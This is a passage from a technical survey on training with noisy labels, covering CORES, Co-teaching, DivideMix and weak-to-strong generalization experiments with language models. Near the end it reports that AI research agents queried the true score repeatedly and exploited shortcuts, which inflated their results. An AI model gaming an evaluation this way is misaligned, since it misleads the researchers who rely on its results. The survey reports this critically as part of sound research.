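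During its warm-up for asymmetric noise, DivideMix penalizes confident predictions to keep the losses spread out. CORES evaluates each image separately, so it doesn't need the losses to be spread out across the dataset. It keeps an image if the loss on the given label is smaller than the average loss over all possible labels. If the network rates a picture 91 percent likely to be a cat and 1 percent likely to be each of nine other classes, the loss is 0.09 for "cat" and 4.61 for any other label, with an average of 4.15. CORES would keep the image if its given label were "cat" and reject it otherwise.

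This rule never rejects a correct label that the network gives a probability above 1/K, because the loss for that label is below log K and the average loss over all labels is at least log K. With two classes, the rule keeps exactly the labels that the network gives a probability above 50 percent, which are the ones that match its prediction. CORES therefore has the same weakness on two-class tasks as other methods that select by agreement.

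The main guarantee for the CORES loss also assumes that, on every image, the correct label is more likely than any other. Under this condition, and with a suitable β, minimizing the CORES loss on noisy labels is equivalent to minimizing cross-entropy on clean ones. The coin-toss labeler meets the condition, but the background labeler doesn't. Cheng and colleagues note that Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing pictures with real label errors, also violates it because of its "knitwear" and "sweater" classes.

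They tested the same methods under symmetric and instance-dependent noise, with the same share of wrong labels in both cases. These are the results on CIFAR-10 with a 34-layer ResNet:

| Method | 40% symmetric | 40% instance-dependent | 60% symmetric | 60% instance-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.9% | 75.2% | 74.1% | 44.6% |
| Loss correction | 83.3% | 82.7% | 75.3% | 41.6% |
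| Generalized cross-entropy | 87.1% | 69.0% | 82.5% | 32.9% |
| CORES | 88.3% | 82.8% | 82.1% | 79.7% |
| CORES, rejected images kept as unlabeled | 93.8% | 88.5% | 89.8% | 85.5% |

At a 60 percent error rate, errors that depend on the image lower accuracy by 30 points with ordinary training, 50 with generalized cross-entropy, and only about 2 with CORES. Generalized cross-entropy gives less weight to labels with low predicted probability, which helps against random errors but reinforces wrong labels that the network has already learned to predict.

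Co-teaching, which trains on small-loss examples, also did badly at the higher noise rates. At 20 percent instance-dependent noise, it was slightly more accurate than ordinary training (88.7 percent compared with 87.2). It was 6 points less accurate at 40 percent noise and 10 points less accurate at 60 percent, reaching 34.6 percent. Cheng and colleagues found that Co-teaching separated correct labels from wrong ones consistently well under symmetric noise but poorly at 60 percent instance-dependent noise.

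On CIFAR-100 with 60 percent label noise, the version of CORES that keeps the rejected images reached 63.1 percent accuracy under instance-dependent noise and 59.2 percent under symmetric noise. Ordinary training did worse under instance-dependent noise, reaching 25.3 percent compared with 37.4 percent under symmetric noise. The type of noise therefore doesn't determine the difficulty by itself, and some of the difference may come from how well the CORES settings suited each test.

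### Ignoring the noise

The theory suggests that if relative signal strength is high on most images, a classifier can be trained on the noisy labels as if they were correct. Zhu and colleagues trained a linear classifier this way on frozen DINOv2 features, and it reached 95.7 percent accuracy on the CIFAR-10N Worst labels and 83.2 percent on CIFAR-100N. The CIFAR-100N accuracy is 12 points above the DivideMix result that Wei and colleagues reported.

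Zhu and colleagues claim the best results at every noise level, but their table lists ProMix, a 2022 method, at 96.3 percent on the Worst labels. They took that figure from a public leaderboard. Most of their advantage comes from DINOv2, which was trained on far more images than CIFAR contains. The same linear classifier scored below DivideMix on both datasets with features from a 50-layer ResNet.

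Correcting for label noise added little when the features were already good. Zhu and colleagues tried four noise-resistant training methods, including ELR, on the DINOv2 features. The best method raised accuracy by one point, to 96.7 percent, when trained on the Worst labels, and none raised it on CIFAR-100N.

Freezing the features mattered much more. The next table compares a linear classifier on frozen features with a network that starts from that classifier and then trains all its weights:

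| Pretrained features | Clean, frozen | Clean, all weights trained | Worst, frozen | Worst, all weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 90.2% | 95.9% | 85.3% | 71.9% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive | 92.5% | 94.1% | 87.9% | 65.0% |
| DINOv2, small version | 96.1% | 98.2% | 91.1% | 67.4% |

Training all the weights helps when the labels are clean but lowers accuracy by 13 to 24 points on the Worst labels, only 60 percent of which are correct. Ignoring the noise therefore works for a simple classifier on good features but not for a large network that can memorize the labels.

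Zhu and colleagues estimated relative signal strength on the Worst labels by training one linear classifier on clean labels and another on the noisy ones, then comparing their predictions on test images. They conjecture that the signal is zero on at most 4 percent of the images, even though 40 percent of the labels are wrong. According to their fitted curve, the signal strength is below 0.1 on at most about 11 percent of the images.

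The 4 percent estimate is close to the 3.5 points of accuracy that the linear classifier lost compared with training on clean labels. The estimate relies on predictions from the same kind of classifier, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. Any pattern in the human errors that the classifier failed to learn would also be missing from the estimate.

Learning is also slower when signal strength varies between images. With the curve Zhu and colleagues fitted, halving the data-dependent part of the error bound takes about 11 times as many labels, compared with four times when every image has at least a fixed signal strength.

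The linear classifier also shows how much the arrangement of errors matters near 50 percent. Zhu and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 with Xia and colleagues' instance-dependent noise, and with labels flipped at random:

| Wrong labels | Symmetric | Instance-dependent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.3% | 99.1% |
| 20% | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| 30% | 99.1% | 98.2% |
| 40% | 99.1% | 93.4% |
| 50% | 99.1% | 74.7% |

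The paper doesn't say which features it used for the instance-dependent column, but only DINOv2's gave accuracies this high among those it tests. Up to 30 percent noise, the two kinds are almost equally harmless. At 50 percent, the classifier makes hardly any mistakes under symmetric noise but is wrong on a quarter of the images under instance-dependent noise. This fits the estimate that most images have a single dominant wrong label, which becomes about as common as the correct one when half the labels are wrong.

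Cheng and colleagues' results at 60 percent noise show that 50 percent noise isn't a hard limit with ten classes. It would be a hard limit with two classes, but none of these experiments tests instance-dependent noise on a two-class task.

### Recent work

Newer methods try to separate mislabeled images from correctly labeled but difficult ones. Both kinds can have a high loss, so small-loss selection discards both. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure called the "wrong event", which tracks both how difficult each image is and how likely its label is to be correct.

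Their method collects this information while training a base model, then continues training that model with a loss that weights each image according to a probabilistic model of its wrong events. Zhang and colleagues report better accuracy than earlier methods on six synthetic and real-world benchmarks, with nearly 75 percent less storage and computing time, and without tuning settings for each dataset. Separating difficulty from error should help with human labels, where the two overlap. It would help little with the background labeler, whose wrong labels are easy for the network and agree with its predictions.

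Jump-teaching, which selects images using an earlier state of the same network, has a similar limitation. It corrects a mistake only if the earlier and later states differ on it, so it will not correct mistakes caused by a pattern that the network learns early and keeps. Ji and colleagues claim leading results on instance-dependent noise, but their 2026 conference paper gives no figures for it.

Results on datasets with real label errors vary widely. On WebVision, a large set of web images, Jump-teaching reached 75.6 percent accuracy, 12 points above both Co-teaching and the next-best method in the comparison. On Clothing1M, where an estimated 38 percent of the labels are wrong, it reached 71.9 percent, 4 points above Co-teaching. Cheng and colleagues had already reported 73.2 percent on Clothing1M for CORES in 2020, though they chose the best epoch using clean test labels. By comparison,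 Jump-teaching's lead over Co-teaching was 56 points on CIFAR-10 with 80 percent symmetric noise.

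## Strong models trained on weak models' labels

How well a strong model performs after training on a weaker model's labels depends on whether it learns the weaker model's mistakes along with the task. In 2023, Burns and colleagues tested this on language models and found that the strong models copied some of the weaker models' mistakes but not all.

### The language tasks

They used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. The 22 tasks cover ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and other subjects. They turned multiple-choice questions into two-class tasks by pairing each question with one possible answer at a time and asking whether that answer was correct. They kept equal numbers of correct and wrong answers per question. If one class still made up more than 55 percent of a dataset, they randomly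 dropped examples from that class until the two classes were equal.

The weak model trained on half of each dataset and then labeled the other half with probabilities, called soft labels, such as 70 percent "correct" and 30 percent "wrong". The strong model trained on these labels for up to two epochs. Burns and colleagues chose the stopping point by how well the strong model predicted weak labels on held-out examples, so choosing it required no clean labels.

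They also tested chess puzzles, where the model has to find the best move, and reward modeling, where it predicts which of two ChatGPT answers a person preferred. The table gives the performance gap recovered (PGR) with ordinary training on the weak labels:

| Task | PGR | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20%, often over 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
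| Chess puzzles | Near 0 for the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | PGR falls |
| Reward modeling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Little benefit |

Reward modeling is a choice between two options, like the language tasks, so the number of classes doesn't explain why its PGR is so much lower. Burns and colleagues don't identify the reason, but PGR rose by 10 to 20 percentage points when they first trained the strong model to predict the text of the ChatGPT answers, without showing it which answers people preferred. This extra training resembles self-supervised pretraining on images, and the gain suggests that the model's original features didn't separate the preferred answers from the others clearly enough.

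### Image labels from AlexNet

Burns and colleagues also ran one experiment on images. The supervisor, a 2012 convolutional network called AlexNet, labeled photographs from ImageNet. The students were linear classifiers on frozen features from DINO, a self-supervised method. Burns and colleagues trained them on 40,000 images with AlexNet's labels and tested them on 10,000 others.

| Student's features | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
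|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO, ViT-B/8 (a vision transformer) | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

The student with the better features was more accurate but closed a smaller share of its gap. With the transformer's features, the student remained 10.7 points below its ceiling.

This experiment also addresses a weakness of the language results. The pretraining data for GPT-4 models probably included similar questions and answers, which may have made the models' knowledge easier to bring out, whereas DINO's pretraining used no class labels.

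The experiment didn't compare AlexNet's errors with random ones, so it doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from the pattern of AlexNet's mistakes. Random errors barely harmed Zhu and colleagues' linear classifiers on CIFAR-10, but those classifiers had 5,000 training images per class, while the students in this experiment had about 40.

### How many mistakes the student copies

Burns and colleagues found that students' agreement with their supervisors was often noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy. This can't happen with purely random errors, so the students must have learned some of the supervisors' mistakes.

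In a two-class task, the number of shared mistakes follows from three figures. Suppose that a supervisor is 70 percent accurate, its student is 80 percent accurate, and they agree on 75 percent of inputs. Out of 100 inputs, the supervisor is wrong on 30 and the student on 20. They disagree on 25, which are the inputs where exactly one of them is wrong. This leaves 12.5 inputs on which both are wrong, so the student repeats about 42 percent of the supervisor's mistakes. If their mistakes were unrelated, it would repeat only 20 percent. (These numbers are invented to show the calculation.)

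Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. This was surprising because Burns and colleagues trained the students to predict the supervisor's labels, and a larger model has more capacity to learn the errors in them. They tentatively suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller models when there is little fine-tuning data. Rolnick and colleagues had also found that larger networks were more robust to label errors, but those errors were random. Burns and colleagues warn that the trend may not continue if the supervisors are people, because future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say.

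When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first epoch. The student had begun to learn the supervisor's mistakes as a general pattern that also applies to new inputs. Memorizing individual labels can't explain the drop, because the student had seen each example at most once by then.

Stopping training when accuracy peaks would therefore help, but finding the peak requires clean labels. On the language tasks, stopping by clean test accuracy gave a PGR about 15 points higher than training to the end, and 10 points higher than stopping by agreement with held-out weak labels. On reward modeling the gain was about 5 points. The image experiments have the same problem, with a gap between best and last accuracy, but their accuracy falls for a different reason.

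More weak labels wouldn't solve it either. Burns and colleagues point out that a student trained on unlimited weak labels should end up imitating its supervisor perfectly, which would give a PGR of zero.

With limited data, however, more weak labels can help. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) trained a small network on data labeled by a weaker one. With 75 examples, the student fitted every label and did about as well as its supervisor. With 2,000, it also outperformed the supervisor. In a third run with a different number of examples, its test accuracy became nearly perfect and then fell as training continued.

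### Different errors at the same accuracy

Burns and colleagues also tested directly whether the kind of error matters when the supervisor's accuracy stays the same. They first trained linear classifiers on a mid-sized language model's features for SciQ, a set of science questions. The supervisor could use only some of the features, while the student could use all of them and so could reproduce the supervisor exactly. The supervisor trained on 10,000 examples and labeled another 13,000 for the student.

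| Errors in the labels | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| Mistakes of a classifier with fewer features | Little better than its supervisor |
| Random flips, with the same overall accuracy | Much more accurate than its labels |
| Mistakes of a 300-feature classifier, plus random flips | About as accurate as the 300-feature classifier |

The last row shows that a student can remove the random part of the errors and still keep the systematic part. Suppose a supervisor follows a rule that is right 60 percent of the time, and a quarter of its labels are then flipped at random, leaving 55 percent correct. A student that behaved as in this experiment would recover the rule and reach about 60 percent accuracy, no matter how well its features separated the true classes.

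Burns and colleagues then fine-tuned whole language models on several of the original tasks. They took the correct labels and flipped just enough of them to match the accuracy of a weak model. They chose the labels to flip in five ways:

- at random
- on the longest prompts
- on the shortest prompts
- on the examples where the strong model, trained on correct labels, was least confident
- on the examples where that model was most confidently correct

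PGR varied widely between these versions and the real weak labels. With random flips, accuracy often improved throughout training, because the student learned the task without learning the errors. When the errors were on the longest prompts, the student learned the pattern very quickly. With real weak labels, accuracy often improved at first, and then the student learned its supervisor's errors. So weak models' errors are harder to learn than a simple rule about length, but more harmful than random errors with the same frequency.

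In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's answer to every prompt, so the student could imitate its supervisor by copying a word. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, meaning the student barely outperformed its supervisor.

### How a student can correct its supervisor

In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) object to treating weak labels as noisy labels. The weak model is either always right or always wrong on a given input, so its errors on that input can't average out. If the student corrects such an error, the correction has to come from what it learned on other inputs.

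Their explanation relies on neighbors, such as two paraphrases of the same film review. If the supervisor mislabels only one of them, a student that tends to give paraphrases the same answer can't copy the mistake without also getting the other one wrong, which increases its training loss. Where most neighbors have correct labels, the student fits the labels best by not copying the mistake.

Lang and colleagues turn this into an upper limit on the student's error for inputs of one true class:

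student's error ≤ 2α/(1 − 2α) × u + d + α × (1 − 1.5c)

Here α is the supervisor's error rate, which must be below one half, d is how often the student disagrees with the supervisor, and u is the share of inputs on which the student gives different answers to neighbors. The value c measures how well neighbors connect the correctly labeled inputs to the mislabeled ones. If c is 1, any large enough group of correctly labeled inputs has neighbors among at least an equal share of the mislabeled ones. If c is near 0, some of these groups have almost no mislabeled neighbors. Random flips would give a high c because they fall everywhere. A supervisor that mislabels all outdoor cats would give a low c because an outdoor cat's neighbors are mostly other outdoor cats.

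The formula also shows why supervisor accuracy near 50 percent is a problem. The factor in front of u is 0.67 when the supervisor is wrong 20 percent of the time and 9 when it is wrong 45 percent of the time. If the student is inconsistent on 5 percent of inputs, the first term rises from about 3 percentage points to 45. At 45, that term alone equals the supervisor's error rate, which leaves little room for the theorem to guarantee an improvement. The student may still do better than the theorem guarantees.

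Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews. Their supervisor was a crude rule that labeled a review positive if it used "incredible" more often than "horrible", and negative if it used "horrible" more often. The student was a linear classifier on frozen features from a language model.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error | 11% | 33% |
| Student's error, worst of five runs | 4% | 35% |
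| Estimated c | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The student corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones. This fits the theory, but the rule was also three times as likely to be wrong on positive reviews, so the connection between neighbors may not be the only reason for the difference.

In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that the student's error differs from the supervisor's by at most C × √D, where C is a constant and D measures how far the student's predicted probabilities are from the supervisor's. Error here means a distance between probabilities, so the bound does not translate directly into accuracy. A student can therefore improve on its supervisor only by disagreeing with it, but ordinary training on weak labels is designed to minimize that disagreement.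 Random errors don't create this conflict, because a student can't learn to predict them on new inputs.

### The confidence loss

The most successful method in Burns and colleagues lets the student act partly as its own supervisor. It trains on this target instead of the weak label alone:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own answer

Here α is a weight, not the error rate from the previous formula. The student's own answer is its current prediction, rounded to 0 or 1. Burns and colleagues raised α steadily from zero to 0.75 for the largest students, and to 0.5 for the others, during the first fifth of training. The student therefore learns mostly from the supervisor at the beginning, much as DivideMix learns from all the noisy labels during its warm-up.

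The confidence loss is a form of relabeling, and Burns and colleagues relate it to M-correction, which also trains on a blend of the label and the network's prediction. M-correction and DivideMix estimate the probability that each label is correct and give more weight to the likelier ones, while the confidence loss uses the same α for every example.

Suppose the supervisor assigns an answer a probability of 70 percent, while the student assigns it 20 percent, which rounds to 0. The target is then 35 percent when α is 0.5 and 17.5 percent when α is 0.75. Once α reaches 0.5, the target can never favor the supervisor's answer over the student's, even if the supervisor assigns its answer 100 percent. The supervisor still affects how confident the student becomes, and it can change the student's answer indirectly through other examples.

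The rounding also forces an even split between the classes. In a batch of 32 examples, the 16 that the student rates highest get a 1 and the other 16 get a 0. This has a similar purpose to the balance penalty in DivideMix and also assumes that the true proportions are known. Forcing an even split usually made little difference, but it helped significantly in a few cases.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. The student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, and in a few cases it agreed with the correct answers more often than with the weak labels it had trained on. Results also depended less on when training stopped. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, choosing the stopping point by accuracy on correct labels instead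 of weak labels improved PGR by about 15 points with ordinary training but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

Burns and colleagues repeatedly checked results against correct answers while developing their methods, but they tuned the settings only on smaller models and eight of the datasets. The gain with the largest model is therefore unlikely to come from tuning alone.

The method was slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students. On some datasets, it helped little or did harm when the supervisor and student were close in size. It also failed on some datasets where larger models did worse even with correct labels. When the prompt contained the supervisor's answer, the method raised average PGR only to 0.046 ± 0.108, compared with around 0.8 on the original tasks. A student that has already learned to copy its supervisor will mostly reinforce the supervisor's answers when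 it trains on its own.

The research group EleutherAI repeated the test with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21, but statistical tests gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, which is weak evidence. EleutherAI estimates that these models fall in a size range where the confidence loss also made little difference in the original experiments.

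### Other methods from label-noise research

Burns and colleagues tried several other methods, most of which did not help:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Generalized cross-entropy, a noise-resistant loss | No improvement |
| Adding random errors to the weak labels | Less imitation early on, but no gain in accuracy |
| Stronger weight decay, dropout or small low-rank updates | No significant improvement |
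| Training for the same answer on rephrased inputs | No improvement on the datasets tested |
| Averaging the model's weights during training | No improvement |
| Training a linear classifier first, then the whole model | No improvement |

These tests were preliminary and not carefully tuned, so better versions might work. But the failure of generalized cross-entropy is consistent with its poor results under instance-dependent noise on CIFAR-10.

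The failure of rephrasing is more surprising, because several of the best results on CIFAR-10 depended on consistency between altered copies of an image. A language model may already treat paraphrases alike after pretraining, in which case the extra training would add little. Burns and colleagues do not test this explanation.

Burns and colleagues cite Co-teaching and DivideMix but do not list either among the methods they tried. There seems to be no published test of either method on a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels. *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching* (2025) applies small-loss selection to another model's labels, but the labels come from a vision-language model and the students are fast object detectors, so the paper doesn't test whether a student can surpass a weaker supervisor.

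EleutherAI tested simpler forms of selection and relabeling. For selection, it trained a nearest-neighbor or linear classifier on the strong model's features and the weak labels, then dropped the 10 percent of examples where the classifier disagreed most with the label. It also tried TopoFilter, a method from label-noise research that keeps examples connected to others with the same label. For relabeling, it replaced the weak labels with the classifier's predictions. It also used a trained student to relabel the data for a fresh copy of itself, and did this twice.

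None of these methods consistently improved on ordinary weak-to-strong training, and those based on simple classifiers did badly on many datasets. EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already draw out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. That would explain the results, but dropping only 10 percent of the labels is also a limited test, because many wrong labels remain if the supervisor makes many more mistakes than that.

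Relabeling also has a theoretical limit. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyzes a strong model that infers its task from the weak labels and then corrects them. This works if the labels clearly indicate the intended task, but if the supervisor's bias makes a different task look more likely, the corrected labels still have a large error.

More recent results are much better, though harder to interpret. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, search for better training methods. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, including training on only the most confident weak labels, and reached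 a PGR of 0.23 at best. Nine agents working in parallel reached 0.97 in five days. Several of their methods resemble those for noisy image labels:

| Method | PGR |
|---|---|
| Estimate each label's chance of being wrong, then relabel | 0.78 |
| Keep the half of the labels that best fit the strong model's features | 0.75 |
| Train on the most confident half of the labels, then on all of them | 0.68 |
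| Soften the labels of examples on which the loss hardly falls | 0.62 |

The relabeling method is related to loss correction, but it estimates a separate error probability for each example. The estimate depends on the supervisor's confidence, the strong model's answer before training, how stable that answer is across prompts, and whether the two models agree. The method then combines the weak label with the strong model's original answer, trains the student on the result, and repeats the estimate using the student's predictions.

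These scores probably overstate how well these methods would work without clean labels. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and received the true PGR each time, which gave them far more outside information than DivideMix used to choose its settings. They also exploited shortcuts, such as noticing that the most common answer to a math problem was often correct. Using that answer requires no weak supervisor.

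Wen and colleagues tested two of the methods on other data. The best one also worked for checking math and code, while the other worked only for math. The relabeling method improved the result by only 0.5 points when they tried it with Claude Sonnet 4 and their production training system, a gain that could be due to chance. They attribute this to the strong model's initial answers, which gave too weak a signal to correct the labels.

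### Supervisors close to chance

There doesn't seem to be a published experiment that trains a strong model on two-class labels from a weak model that is only about 55 percent accurate. The nearest evidence is a test in which Burns and colleagues kept only the 5 to 20 percent of examples in each class on which the weak model was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were around 60 percent accurate, but not when they were 70 to 80 percent accurate.

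It worked because the supervisors' probabilities were usually well calibrated, meaning that about 90 percent of the labels with 90 percent confidence were correct. Suppose a supervisor gives the right answer with certainty on one two-choice question in ten and guesses on the rest, which makes it 55 percent accurate overall. If its probabilities are calibrated, the student can train on the tenth of the labels that are certain. Each soft label then carries 0.1 bits of information on average, which works out to about 14 times as much as a label that is 55 percent likely to be correct on every input.

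The student would then have to generalize from the questions the supervisor can answer to those it can't. Lang and colleagues' experiment on film reviews shows that this is possible. Their rule gave no label to reviews that used "incredible" and "horrible" equally often, including those that used neither. The student never trained on these reviews, but it misclassified at most 16 percent of the negative ones and at most 29 percent of the positive ones.

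The questions a weak model can answer are often the easy ones. Burns and colleagues trained models only on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. The models did well on the average puzzle, but on hard puzzles they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse.

In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2024) study two-class tasks in which the weak labels become almost indistinguishable from random guesses as the problem grows. They prove that the student either learns the task or ends up guessing too, depending on the conditions. Their proof assumes simplified, normally distributed data and a student with more parameters than training examples, so it doesn't show which outcome to expect from a language model.

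Training on a weak model's labels may improve a strong model's features even when the strong model's own outputs are poor. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a strong model on weak labels, then trained a linear classifier on its features with correct labels. This classifier reached 78 percent accuracy on average, compared with 72 percent for a linear classifier on the original features and 82 percent for a model fine-tuned entirely on correct labels. Training on the weak labels had therefore made the right answers easier to read from the features, even though the strong model's own answers were less accurate than the classifier's.
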